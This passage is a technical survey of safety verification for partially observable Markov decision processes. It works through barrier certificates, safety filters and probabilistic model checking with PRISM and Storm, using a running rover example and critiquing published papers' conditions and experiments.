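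Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. A rover can take a short corridor that may be covered with impassable sand, or a longer detour that is always safe. Sand is passable if it is either large and smooth or small and angular, and impassable otherwise. All four types are equally likely. The rover measures the size, then the texture, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.01.

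The rover's finite-state controller measures the texture in two nodes. In the "large" node, which the controller enters after a reading of large, the rover takes the corridor if the texture reading is smooth. In the "small" node, the rover takes the corridor if the texture reading is angular.

Suppose the sand is in fact large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. The rover enters it if exactly one of the two readings is wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. Now let nature choose any error probability between 0.01 and 0.11 for each measurement. Its worst fixed choice is 0.11 for both, and the rover then enters the sand with probability

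0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.196

If the probabilities can change, nature can treat the two nodes differently. In the "large" node a wrong texture reading sends the rover into the sand, so the worst error probability is still 0.11. In the "small" node the size reading was already wrong, and now a correct texture reading sends the rover into the sand. The worst error probability there is only 0.01:

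0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.99 = 0.207

The calculation is the same for small, smooth sand. Half of the sand types are impassable, so the overall probability of getting stuck is 0.0099 in the nominal model, 0.098 with fixed probabilities and 0.103 with changing ones. A requirement that this probability be at most 0.1 holds if the sensor's error rates are fixed and fails if they can change. Kraske and colleagues report the same difference as an expected reward, with 1 for crossing the corridor, 0.9 for the detour and 0 for getting stuck. The worst-case expected reward is 0.8521 with fixed probabilities and 0.8466 with changing ones.

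Fixed probabilities are a special case of probabilities that are allowed to change, so a proof of safety for the changing case also holds for the fixed one. However, a check that allows changes may reject a system that is safe when the probabilities are fixed. The changing case is also easier to compute. For a given controller, it takes polynomial time with Kraske and colleagues' method, while the best bound they give for the fixed case is exponential.

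The two versions differ only if the same error is harmful in one memory node and helpful in another. For the rover that stops after two lights in a row, a missing light never reduces the risk of being stranded, in any memory node. The lowest detection rate is therefore the worst at every step, so allowing nature to change the rate makes no difference.

### One policy or all policies

Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish fixed-policy verification, which checks one policy, from arbitrary-policy verification, which checks all of them. The two can give different results. In PRISM's language, a POMDP satisfies a formula only if the formula holds under every policy. The policy of always driving on satisfies P≥0.95 [¬stranded U base], but the rover model does not, because a policy that stops before the first move never reaches base.

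The model also fails the opposite formula, P<0.95 [¬stranded U base], because the rover that always drives on violates it. So when a model checker rejects a formula, the engineer learns only that some policy violates it, and other policies may still be acceptable.

If the model is uncertain too, it matters whether one policy has to work in every possible model or each model can have its own. For example, if the rover whose motor may have broken in storage knew the motor's condition, it could drive home or stop accordingly and succeed with certainty. Because it doesn't know, it has to use the same policy in both cases, and the highest probability of success it can guarantee is 0.933. An engineer who found the best policy for each case separately would wrongly conclude that the rover can meet a requirement of 0.95.

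## Proving safety with barrier certificates

A limit on the belief must hold after every history, and a long mission has too many histories to check individually. If engineers know some probabilities only as intervals, even a single history can lead to infinitely many beliefs. A barrier certificate proves safety without tracing any of these histories or beliefs. It is a function of time and belief that is negative at the start, never increases from one step to the next, and is positive at every unsafe belief, so the agent cannot reach one.

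Control engineers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) applied them to interval POMDPs.

### The belief update as a switched system

A switched system follows one of several rules of motion at each step, and each rule is called a mode. A car that behaves differently in each gear is an example. In a POMDP, the thing that moves is the belief:

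b_t = f_a(b_{t−1}, θ, z_t)

Here f_a is the belief update for action a. The action selects the mode, the observation z_t is an external input, and θ stands for the uncertain probabilities, each within its interval. The current belief, the action, the observation and θ together determine the new belief.

If any action may occur at any time, the system has arbitrary switching, and a safety proof covers every policy. A given policy divides the beliefs into regions and assigns an action to each, so the mode depends on the current belief.

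### Three conditions and a short proof

Suppose the requirement is that the belief in the unsafe states is at most λ at step τ. A barrier certificate is a function B(t, b) that meets three conditions:

1. B(τ, b) > 0 for every belief b that violates the limit.
2. B(0, b) < 0 for every possible initial belief b.
3. B(t, f_a(b, θ, z)) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every step t from 1 to τ and every belief b, action a, observation z and allowed θ.

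By the third condition, B never increases, so B(τ, b_τ) ≤ B(0, b₀). B(0, b₀) is negative by the second condition, so B(τ, b_τ) is also negative. If b_τ violated the limit, B(τ, b_τ) would be positive by the first condition, so b_τ does not violate the limit.

For a given policy, the third condition has to hold only for the action the policy picks at b. The condition applies to each step separately, and θ can take any value in the intervals at each step. A certificate therefore covers probabilities that change during the trip as well as fixed ones.

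The 2018 paper applies its limit on belief to each unsafe state separately. With a limit of 0.05, two unsafe states with a belief of 0.04 each would both pass, although the total belief in unsafe states is 0.08. Ahmadi and colleagues corrected this in their 2020 journal paper, *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, by limiting the total instead.

### A certificate for the rover without its light

Suppose the rover has no fault light, and its motor fails with an unknown probability θ of at most 0.03 per move. Let b be the belief that the motor has failed. Each move raises it from b to b + θ(1 − b). To prove that b is at most λ after four moves, take

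B(t, b) = b + 0.03(4 − t) − λ

The middle term is a reserve of 0.03 for each move still to come. The three conditions are easy to check:

1. After four moves the reserve is used up and B = b − λ, which is positive whenever b exceeds λ.
2. At the start b = 0 and B = 0.12 − λ, which is negative for every λ above 0.12.
3. A move adds θ(1 − b) to the belief and removes 0.03 from the reserve. Since θ(1 − b) is at most 0.03, B does not increase.

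This proves the limit for every λ above 0.12. The worst value the belief b reaches is exactly 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 0.115. The certificate is slightly pessimistic because it assumes an increase of 0.03 for every move, while b rises by only 0.03(1 − b).

Only a failure in the first two moves strands the rover, so a version for two moves, with 2 in place of 4, also bounds the risk of being stranded. The bound is 0.06, close to the exact worst case of 0.0591.

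A more flexible formula comes closer to the exact value for four moves. With s = 4 − t for the number of moves left, the quadratic certificate

B(t, b) = b + 0.0275s(1 − b) + 0.0029125s − 0.0004125s² − λ

proves the limit for every λ above 0.11505. The exact value comes from B(t, b) = 1 − (1 − b) × 0.97^(4−t) − λ. This is the highest belief that the rover could still reach from b by the fourth move, minus λ.

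The same construction works for any POMDP and any fixed number of steps. If the highest reachable belief in danger is below λ, then the function that gives the highest belief in danger still reachable from the current point, minus λ, meets all three conditions. So a certificate exists for every system that is safe in this sense, but it may have no simple formula, and calculating it directly could be as hard as the original problem.

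Ahmadi and colleagues extend the method to totals, such as fuel used over a mission. They divide the total budget among the steps and look for a certificate that the expected amount used in each step stays within its share. For the rover without a light, the expected charge used in the four moves is at most 1.03, 1.06, 1.09 and 1.12 units respectively, or 4.30 in total. The exact worst case is 4.29. The certificate limits the expected use, but not the chance of running out.

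### Searching for a certificate by computer

For a larger model, engineers choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and let a computer find values that meet the three conditions. Each condition says that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check in general, but it is obvious if the polynomial is a sum of squares. For example,

x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1

cannot be negative for any x. To find such a decomposition, the computer writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares if some such Q has no negative eigenvalues. Here m = (1, x), and Q has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The search for Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist.

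The first condition requires B to be positive only at unsafe beliefs, so the search includes a multiplier p, which is itself a sum of squares. Let b(U) be the belief in the unsafe states. The solver looks for B, p and a small constant s > 0 such that

B(τ, b) − p(b) × (b(U) − λ) − s is a sum of squares.

Where b(U) exceeds λ, the product is not negative, so B is at least s. Elsewhere, B may be negative. The 2018 paper has a plus sign in front of the multiplier, which would make B positive on the safe beliefs instead. It also has the wrong sign for the multipliers that restrict θ to its intervals, so anyone who implements the method needs to reverse both signs.

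The belief update causes a further difficulty because it is a quotient, not a polynomial. If p now denotes the belief in failure after a move but before the reading, then turning the light on gives the rover the new belief

b′ = 0.9p / (0.05 + 0.85p)

The denominator is the probability that the light comes on, which is always positive, so the computer can multiply both sides of an inequality by it without changing the inequality's direction. This removes the fraction. For instance, b′ ≤ b + c becomes 0.9p ≤ (b + c)(0.05 + 0.85p), which has a polynomial on each side. A certificate of degree d may contain the d-th power of the new belief, so the computer multiplies by the d-th power of the denominator.

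The search takes more computation as the number of states grows. A polynomial of degree 3 has 286 coefficients if the belief covers 10 states and 47,905 if it covers 64, not counting time and the uncertain probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues make the search a linear program, which is much easier to solve, by accepting only matrices Q in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method remains sound because no such Q has a negative eigenvalue, but it finds fewer certificates.

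Failing to find a barrier certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. The degree used in the search may be too low, or the right polynomial may be non-negative without being a sum of squares.

### Why the fault light makes certificates harder to find

Without a light, the belief in failure equals the probability of failure, so a limit on either applies to both. The third condition must hold for every reading, however unlikely, if there is a light.

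The nominal rover's motor fails with probability 0.01 per move. If the light comes on after each of the four moves, the belief in failure rises from 0 to 0.154, 0.777, 0.985 and finally 0.9991. This happens on only 0.7% of trips, but it rules out a certificate for any λ below 0.9991. Along this sequence, B would have to start below zero, never increase, and end above zero, which is impossible. Therefore, no certificate of any degree can prove a limit of 0.05 or even 0.9.

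The obstacle is the limit on the belief, so a better search method would not help. The probability that the motor fails within four moves is still only 0.0394.

### The Mars rover experiment

Ahmadi and colleagues give sudden component failure and structural damage as reasons for their method, citing the damaged-aircraft model, and they list fuel level and velocity as examples of safety requirements. Their experiment tests none of these and instead concerns a sensor's accuracy and the danger of slipping.

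A rover moves on a 4-by-4 grid that contains two rocks. The positions of the rover and the rocks are known, but not whether each rock is scientifically valuable ("good") or not ("bad"). The rover can move, sample a rock it has reached, or check a rock remotely with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. Leaving the grid on the right earns a reward of 10. Sampling a good rock also earns 10, while sampling a bad one brings a penalty of 10. A sand dune lies along the bottom edge, and the probability of slipping there must be at most 0.1.

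In the experiment, rock 1 is good and rock 2 is bad. In one case, the rover checks both rocks from its starting position and drives to the goal once it is confident enough. In the other, it moves closer before checking. Ahmadi and colleagues fixed the degree of the certificate and searched for the highest lower bound on the belief in the correct rock types. They compared these bounds with worst-case values from the model checkers PRISM and Storm.

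| Belief | Step | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: both types correct | 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Case 1: both types correct | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Case 2: rock 1 is good | 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Case 2: rock 2 is bad | 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The lower bounds improve as the degree increases and, as expected, never exceed the model checker's values. At degree 3 they reach 87% to 95% of those values. On a grid this small, however, the model checker alone gives a better answer. Certificates would be more valuable for a model too large for a model checker, but the paper does not test such a model or report computing times.

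The sensor probabilities are also odd. In the first case, the paper puts the probability of a correct reading between 0.1 and 0.2, with a nominal value of 0.2. A sensor with two possible readings is least informative when it is right half the time. One that is wrong 90% of the time is very informative, because the rover can invert its readings. The second case has the same problem, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.42 and a nominal value of 0.42.

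These numbers may really be the probabilities of a wrong reading. Either way, the nominal value in each interval is the one closest to 0.5, so the experiment never tests a sensor that is less informative than expected.

The meaning of the bounds in the table is also unclear. The theorem covers every sequence of readings, including misleading ones. Suppose each rock is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and readings are right 80% of the time. One misleading reading lowers the belief in a rock's true type from 0.5 to 0.2. After one such reading for each rock, the belief in the true types of both rocks is 0.04, which is below even the weakest bound of 0.12. The bounds may describe an average over readings, but the paper's conditions contain no such average.

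### Which belief does the policy use?

A policy in this framework picks its action from the belief, and the certificate follows a belief that depends on the true value of θ. An agent that does not know θ cannot compute this belief and has to assume some value, so its own belief may differ considerably from the one the certificate follows.

With the wide intervals used earlier, for example, the correct belief in failure after one light can be as high as 0.595. A policy that stops the rover when this belief exceeds one half would stop it here. The real rover computes a belief of 0.154 from the nominal rates and drives on. A certificate for the first policy could prove the safety of a rover that behaves differently from the one the engineers built.

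A certificate that covers every action avoids this problem, because it does not matter why the rover chose to drive. For a given policy, engineers can track two beliefs, one updated with the unknown θ and one with the nominal values. The policy uses the nominal belief to select actions, and the safety limit applies to the other. This doubles the number of belief variables, which raises the number of coefficients from 286 to 1,771 for 10 states and degree 3. A finite-state controller also avoids the problem, since it needs no belief.

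### Safety at all times

A certificate for step τ covers only that step. To cover a mission of any length, the 2020 journal paper uses a set of beliefs that the agent can never leave. The set consists of all beliefs where V ≤ 1, for a function V similar to the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use to prove stability. If V(b₀) ≤ 1, and no action or observation can increase V from any belief in the set, then V stays at or below 1 forever. All reachable beliefs then lie in the set, though it may also contain unreachable ones. The agent is safe at all times if the set contains no unsafe belief.

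Suppose a rover without a light has a motor that fails with probability 0.03 per move, but a failed motor starts working again with probability 0.27 per move. Each move then changes the belief in failure from b to 0.03 + 0.7b. Take

V(b) = ((b − 0.1) / 0.1)²

A move multiplies the distance between b and 0.1 by 0.7, so it multiplies V by 0.49. At the start b = 0 and V = 1, so all later beliefs satisfy V ≤ 1 and lie between 0 and 0.2. The upper bound of 0.2 is sound but twice as high as necessary, because the actual belief climbs towards 0.1 and never passes it. Since failures are no longer permanent, the bound does not limit the chance that the motor fails at some point during the mission.

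The example also shows a minor error in the theorem, which requires V to decrease strictly at every step. When b is exactly 0.1, V is already at its minimum of 0 and cannot decrease. The proof works as long as V does not increase.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested this method on a model of a website that shows advertisements to users with low, medium or high interest. They checked whether the site could ever become certain that a user's interest was high. They could not rule this out with functions of degree 1, but they did with functions of degree 3. A hand calculation gives a stronger result. The probability of high interest is at most 0.7 before a reading and at most 0.924 after the most favourable one.

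### Splitting the search into parts

The journal paper also proposes to make the search easier by finding a separate certificate for each action and then combining them. But it requires each certificate to be non-increasing under every action, not just its own, so each one meets all the original conditions and is as hard to find as a single certificate. The searches can run in parallel, and combining several functions V can give a smaller set of possible beliefs.

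A second proposal applies to a given policy and assigns a certificate to each region of beliefs in which the policy takes the same action. Each certificate is easier to find because it has to work for only one action. However, the paper's conditions do not cover a belief that crosses from one region to another, so an unsafe system can satisfy the conditions and be declared safe.

Suppose a rover without a light takes a rough track while its belief in failure is below 0.5 and waits otherwise. The track breaks a healthy motor with probability 0.6. The belief is 0 at the start, 0.6 after one step and still 0.6 after two, so it violates a limit of 0.55. Yet two simple functions satisfy all the conditions:

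- B₁ = −1 for beliefs below 0.5. It has to be positive only at unsafe beliefs in its own region, and there are none.
- B₂ = b − 0.55 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. It is negative at the initial belief and positive at the unsafe ones, and waiting does not change it.

Engineers can repair the method by requiring that, when a step leads from region i to region j, B_j after the step is no higher than B_i before it. In the example, B would jump from −1 to 0.05, so the search would correctly reject this pair.

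The paper's other case study, on machine teaching, uses certificates for separate regions. In machine teaching, a program chooses examples that lead a learner to a target idea, here one of 16 cells in a 4 by 4 grid. For one target, a method called Ada-L had a certificate that the belief in the target would be at least 0.8 after 6 examples, while a simpler method called Myopic needed 11. For a second target, Ada-L needed 9, and the search found no certificate for Myopic. Myopic also did worse in simulations, which are better evidence because a failed search does not prove that a method is worse and the conditions for regions have the gap described above.

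### Barrier functions for teams of robots

A barrier function requires no search for a polynomial because its formula comes directly from the safety requirement. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach for teams of robots that share all their readings without delay. A barrier function h is non-negative at safe beliefs, which is the reverse of the sign convention for a certificate. If b(U), the believed probability of danger, must not exceed λ, the natural choice is h(b) = λ − b(U).

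The team has to choose actions that keep h from falling too quickly. In the simplest version,

h(b_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) × h(b_t), with α between 0 and 1

If h starts at or above zero, it can never become negative. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a belief in danger of 0.02 gives h = 0.08. The next value of h must be at least 0.04, so the next belief in danger can be at most 0.06.

The team checks this condition at each step. A filter first tests the action that the ordinary policy recommends. If that action fails, the filter tests all the others and picks the passing action whose immediate reward is closest to the original's. The algorithm specifies no fallback if every action fails.

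Ahmadi and colleagues simulated a drone, a small tracked robot and a wheeled Segway that had to fetch a sample. Each robot had five actions, so the filter had up to 125 combinations to test. Each action had to bring the Segway into a passable cell with probability at least 0.95. The unfiltered policy sent the Segway close to impassable ground, while the filtered one took a longer route along a wall. Both policies fetched the sample, so the simulation shows that the filter can change a route but not that it prevents accidents. The limit applies to single steps, so the risk can also add up over a long mission.

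A more serious problem is that the algorithm chooses an action using the next reading, which arrives only after the action. Suppose the rover uses this filter with a belief limit of 0.1. The filter allows the first move if the light will stay off and forbids it if the light will come on, but the rover must move to find out which will happen. A sound filter would have to test every possible reading, and the rover would then never set out.

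Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, extend the filter to missions with a goal as well as a danger. Their logic can require that a condition on the belief always holds or that it eventually holds. For the second kind, the barrier function must rise by a minimum amount at each step:

h(b_{t+1}) − ρ × h(b_t) ≥ ε(1 − ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1 and ε > 0

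This gives a deadline for reaching the goal. In the simulation, the Segway had to avoid the tracked robot and three obstacles with probability above 0.9, and eventually be at the sample with probability above 0.5. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a team that starts with no belief that the Segway is at the sample has about 180 steps to reach the goal. The Segway's ordinary policy kept repeating one action and violated the safety requirement, while the filtered version met both requirements. This algorithm has the same problem with the next reading.

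### Thousands of particles in real time

Filters based on barrier functions have since become much faster. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the belief by particles, which are sample states drawn from it. In one experiment, a robot on air bearings imitates a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. It has to find its way to a repair station by bumping into walls and feeling the impact. Its safety filter runs 50 times per second with 8,000 particles.

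Between measurements, the filter records how close each particle has come to danger, ranks them by this, and keeps all but the worst few safe. Conformal prediction determines how many it must protect, which is 7,921 of the 8,000 for a risk of at most 0.01 between two measurements. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the control inputs that protect enough particles, the one closest to the desired input.

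Vahs and colleagues simulated two tasks 100 times each. Their whole system, which also includes a controller for gathering information, reached the goal safely in 99% of runs on the first task and 95% on the second. The best of the tree-search planners they compared it with succeeded in 56% and 0%, although those planners limit expected cost, not the probability of danger.

The guarantee for a whole mission depends on the assumption that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests. In the rover example, however, a single light is enough to break a limit of 0.1.

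Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee weakens with every measurement. If the risk between two measurements is at most δ, the probability of staying safe through M measurements is at least (1 − δ)^M. One simulated task used δ = 0.1 and five measurements per second. A ten-second run has 50 measurements, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

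*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also combines conformal prediction with this kind of filter and gives a high-probability guarantee for the true state over a limited time.

### Averaging over the readings

Another kind of barrier certificate solves the problem of unlikely readings by directly limiting the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Its value may increase after some random events, as long as it does not increase on average. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) develops more flexible forms of these certificates and uses them to find lower bounds on the probability that a random system stays safe. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that the usual conditions give a lower bound on the exact probability of staying safe, which dynamic programming would compute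 step by step, and then relaxes these conditions to bring the bound closer to the exact value.

This works for the nominal rover with its light. Take

W(t, b) = 1 − (1 − b) × 0.99^(4−t)

W is the probability, given the current belief b, that the motor will have failed by the end of the fourth move. A light raises W and a dark reading lowers it. These changes cancel when weighted by the probabilities of the two readings, so W stays the same on average.

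At the start, W = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.0394, which is the probability of a failure within four moves. The earlier limit from Markov's inequality applied at one point in the trip, but W gives a limit for the whole trip. Because W does not increase on average, the probability that it ever reaches a value x is at most its starting value divided by x. W is never lower than b, the belief in failure, so b reaches one half on at most 0.0394 / 0.5 = 7.9% of trips. The actual figure is 3.4%, the share of trips on which the light comes on twice in a row.

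## Exploring the possible beliefs with a probabilistic model checker

A probabilistic model checker lists as many of the agent's reachable beliefs as it can and puts bounds on the rest, whereas a barrier certificate avoids listing them. The model checker computes the probability of failure averaged over all readings, so an unlikely run of fault lights affects the result only in proportion to its probability.

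### A process whose states are beliefs

The rover cannot observe the condition of its motor directly, but its own belief is always known. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from a standard construction, the belief MDP, which is a fully observed process whose states are beliefs. Taking action a in belief b leads to the updated belief for observation o with probability Pr(o | a, b). For example, the rover's first move leads to a belief in failure of 0.154 with probability 0.0585 and of 0.001 with probability 0.9415. The highest probability of failure is the same in the belief MDP as in the POMDP. A policy for the belief MDP needs no further memory, because the belief already summarises the history.

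Model checkers can solve finite MDPs quickly, but the belief MDP is usually infinite. Although each belief has only finitely many successors, one for each combination of action and reading, a long mission can keep producing new beliefs. Suppose the rover drove back and forth indefinitely and its light stayed off. Its belief in a failed motor would be 0.001062 after one move, 0.001175 after two and 0.001187 after three. It would keep rising towards a limit of about 0.001188 without reaching it, so no belief would occur twice.

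A POMDP without loops always has a finite belief MDP, although it can be exponentially large. The rover makes decisions at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 beliefs on its four-move trip. Checking for a finite belief MDP first is worthwhile. On a cryptography benchmark with 1,972 states, Bork and colleagues found that only 912 beliefs were reachable, and Storm computed the exact answer of 0.33 in 3.5 seconds. An approximation in PRISM took 20 seconds and narrowed the answer only to between 0.33 and 0.79.

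### What no algorithm can decide

Three theoretical results limit what any tool can do:

| Question | Difficulty | Consequence for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at most λ? | Undecidable (Madani, Hanks and Condon) | A tool can return bounds, but may never settle the question |
| Is it at most λ within k steps, with k no larger than the number of states? | PSPACE-complete (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis) | An answer always exists, but computing it may take exponential time |
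| Can some policy reach a goal with probability exactly 1? | Decidable in exponential time | A tool can give a definite yes or no |

The undecidability arises because the best policy may need to remember the entire history, which has no maximum length. The last question is easier because it depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, so an algorithm can go through them all.

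The "exactly 1" condition is essential here. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives an example in which an agent that waits n times before acting earns 1 − (½)ⁿ on average. This average gets arbitrarily close to 1 as n grows, but no finite n reaches it. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is also undecidable whether policies can come arbitrarily close to probability 1.

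Many planning algorithms avoid the problem by discounting later events. Bork and colleagues point out that discounting underestimates the probability of a failure after many steps, which makes it unsuitable for some safety analyses. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a certain crash at step 50 would count as a risk of only 0.077.

### Which bound can certify safety

A model checker often cannot compute the exact probability, so it computes a lower and an upper bound. What a bound proves depends on whether it applies to the worst policy or the best one.

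| Quantity | If the lower bound is above λ | If the upper bound is at most λ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability over all policies | Some policy is unsafe | Every policy is safe |
| Lowest failure probability over all policies | No policy is safe | Some policy is safe |

Only an upper bound on the probability of failure can certify safety. A small lower bound is no evidence of safety, because the true probability may be much higher. If the requirement concerns success, as in "reach base with probability at least 0.95", a lower bound on the probability of success is needed instead.

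The deployed policy can be unsafe even if the value in the bottom row is low. An engineer who asks PRISM for the rover's Pmin instead of its Pmax would get 0. That value applies only to a rover that stops in time, but the engineer might mistakenly approve one that always drives on.

### A grid over the beliefs

*Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid. Suppose the rover must decide after two moves whether to drive on or stop. The decision is right if it drives on with a healthy motor or stops with a failed one. If b is the probability it assigns to the motor having failed, driving on is right with probability 1 − b and stopping with probability b. The best choice is therefore right with probability max(b, 1 − b), which forms a V when plotted against b.

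The value of a POMDP is always convex in this way when the agent maximises. Any one policy's value is linear in the belief, and the best policy achieves the highest of these lines. A straight line between two points on a convex curve never lies below the curve, so interpolation between grid points gives an upper bound. The method has four steps:

1. Take all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M, where M is the resolution.
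2. From each of these beliefs, compute the updated belief for every action and reading.
3. Replace each updated belief by a random choice among neighbouring grid beliefs, with weights that average out to the original.
4. Solve the resulting finite MDP.

The third step gives the agent information it would not really have. With M = 2, the grid beliefs in failure are 0, 0.5 and 1. After one light, the rover's belief of 0.154 becomes 0 with probability 0.69 or 0.5 with probability 0.31, and the rover learns which. This extra information makes its decisions look better than they can be.

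The best real rule is to stop only after two lights in a row, which is right with probability 0.9862. The grid gives an upper bound of 1 with M = 1, 0.9887 with M = 2 and 0.9879 with M = 4. These bounds are optimistic because they are upper bounds on the probability of success. The last two prove that no rule can be right 99% of the time, but they don't prove that some rule is right 98% of the time.

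To get the opposite bound, PRISM builds a policy from the grid solution. It steps through the real beliefs, picks the action that looks best at each, and computes the probability that this policy achieves in the POMDP. If the gap between the two bounds is too wide, the user can increase M and repeat.

Norman and colleagues tested the method on two security systems. The policy here belongs to an attacker, and the goal is to find the attacker's highest chance of success, so the upper bound is now the one that certifies safety. One system, the NRL pump, passes messages to a high-security network, and the attacker tries to leak a secret bit through the timing of the replies. The other is a protocol for transferring information so that neither party can later deny having taken part.

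| System | States | Most states sharing an observation | M | Grid points | Bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 243 | 3 | 2 | 342 | 0.940 to 0.992 | 0.7 s |
| Pump | 243 | 3 | 40 | 4,845 | 0.940 to 0.941 | 4.0 s |
| Pump with a deadline | 59,287 | 3 | 2 | 86,832 | 0.531 to 0.532 | 285 s |
| Protocol | 1,273 | 9 | 4 | 23,435 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 4.8 s |
| Protocol | 1,273 | 9 | 8 | 318,312 | 0.125 to 0.237 | 305 s |

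If the attacker could see everything, the answer would be 1 in every row. The protocol has far fewer states than the larger pump, but it is harder because up to nine of its states look the same. For n such states, the grid has (M + n − 1)! / (M! (n − 1)!) points. With M = 8, that is 9 points for two states and 12,870 for nine. For a fixed n, the number of points grows polynomially with the resolution M, although *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024), a case study on cleaning robots, describes the growth as exponential. The degree of the polynomial is n − 1, so a fine grid is still infeasible when many states look alike.

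Norman and colleagues also write that the grid method is guaranteed to converge as M increases. This cannot be true of every problem without a step limit, because Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that even approximating the best probability is undecidable for such problems. If the method's upper bound always converged, an algorithm could approximate that probability by combining the upper bound with lower bounds from longer and longer plans.

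### Unfolding the rover's beliefs

Another approach is to start from the initial belief, follow each action and reading, and stop at some point. The model checker then substitutes a bound for the unexplored future, which is called a cut-off. The simplest choice is to assume that every unexplored belief leads to certain failure when computing the upper bound on the probability of failure, and to certain safety when computing the lower bound.

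Suppose the requirement is that no policy strands the rover with probability above 0.05. The worst policy always drives on, and its first two moves can produce the same four histories of the light as before:

| First light | Second light | Probability of this history | Probability of this history and being stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.8856 | 0.0010 |
| Off | On | 0.0559 | 0.0094 |
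| On | Off | 0.0475 | 0.0009 |
| On | On | 0.0110 | 0.0085 |

One more move settles each case, because after the third move the rover is either stranded or has enough charge for the fourth. If the model checker explores only the first history any further, the lower bound is 0.0010. The other three histories have a total probability of 0.1144, so the upper bound is 0.0010 + 0.1144 = 0.1155, allowing for rounding. The interval narrows as the model checker explores more histories:

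| Histories explored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Off, off | 0.0010 | 0.1155 |
| Also off, on | 0.0104 | 0.0689 |
| Also on, off | 0.0114 | 0.0224 |
| All four | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

Three histories are enough to prove the requirement. The fourth and most dangerous, with two lights in a row, is so rare that it can remain unexplored. A threshold of 0.02 would require exploring all four.

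Storm uses better cut-off values. For the upper bound on a maximum, it assumes that the agent can see the true state from then on, which can only help the agent. For the lower bound, it fixes a policy that uses only observations and computes that policy's value from each state. Each bound is the average of its state values, weighted by the belief. In the stranding example, both bounds are 0.0199 without any unfolding, because a policy that maximizes the probability of stranding drives on whatever it observes. The bounds differ when seeing the true state would help the agent. For the decision after two moves, a rover that could see its motor's state would always be right, while one that always drives on is right with probability 0.9801, so the interval before any unfolding is 0.9801 to 1.

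Cut-offs alone work poorly when a belief keeps changing slightly, as it does for the rover whose light stays off. The 2020 method therefore combines them with a grid. It explores beliefs on a coarse grid, cuts off those that matter little or already have close bounds, and solves the resulting MDP. It then refines the grid for observations whose beliefs lie far from any grid point, explores further and solves again. This produces upper bounds on a maximum.

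The 2022 paper adds belief clipping for the lower bounds. Clipping removes a small amount of probability from a belief so that the rest, scaled up to sum to 1, matches another belief. The algorithm removes a probability of 0.000012 to turn the rover's belief of 0.001187 into the earlier 0.001175. It assumes the worst possible outcome for the removed part and uses the earlier belief's value for the rest. An integer program finds the belief that requires the least removal.

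### Benchmarks for Storm

Two of the benchmarks resemble the rover's problem. In one, a robot that cannot see its own position must reach a target, avoid obstacles and recharge at stations before its energy runs out. In the other, a drone must avoid a moving obstacle that it can see only when close. The numbers are probabilities of success under the best policy, so the lower bound is the conservative estimate.

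| Benchmark | States | If everything were visible | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging robot, smaller | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Recharging robot, larger | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Drone with 384 observations | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Drone with 761 observations | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The bounds are from the 2022 experiments, in which Storm found each lower bound in less than a second. PRISM took 77 minutes to find bounds of 0.67 and 0.72 for the smaller robot problem, and ran out of time or memory on the others. The column for full visibility shows how misleading an ordinary MDP can be. The larger robot problem appears almost always solvable there, but under partial observability no policy succeeds more than 51% of the time.

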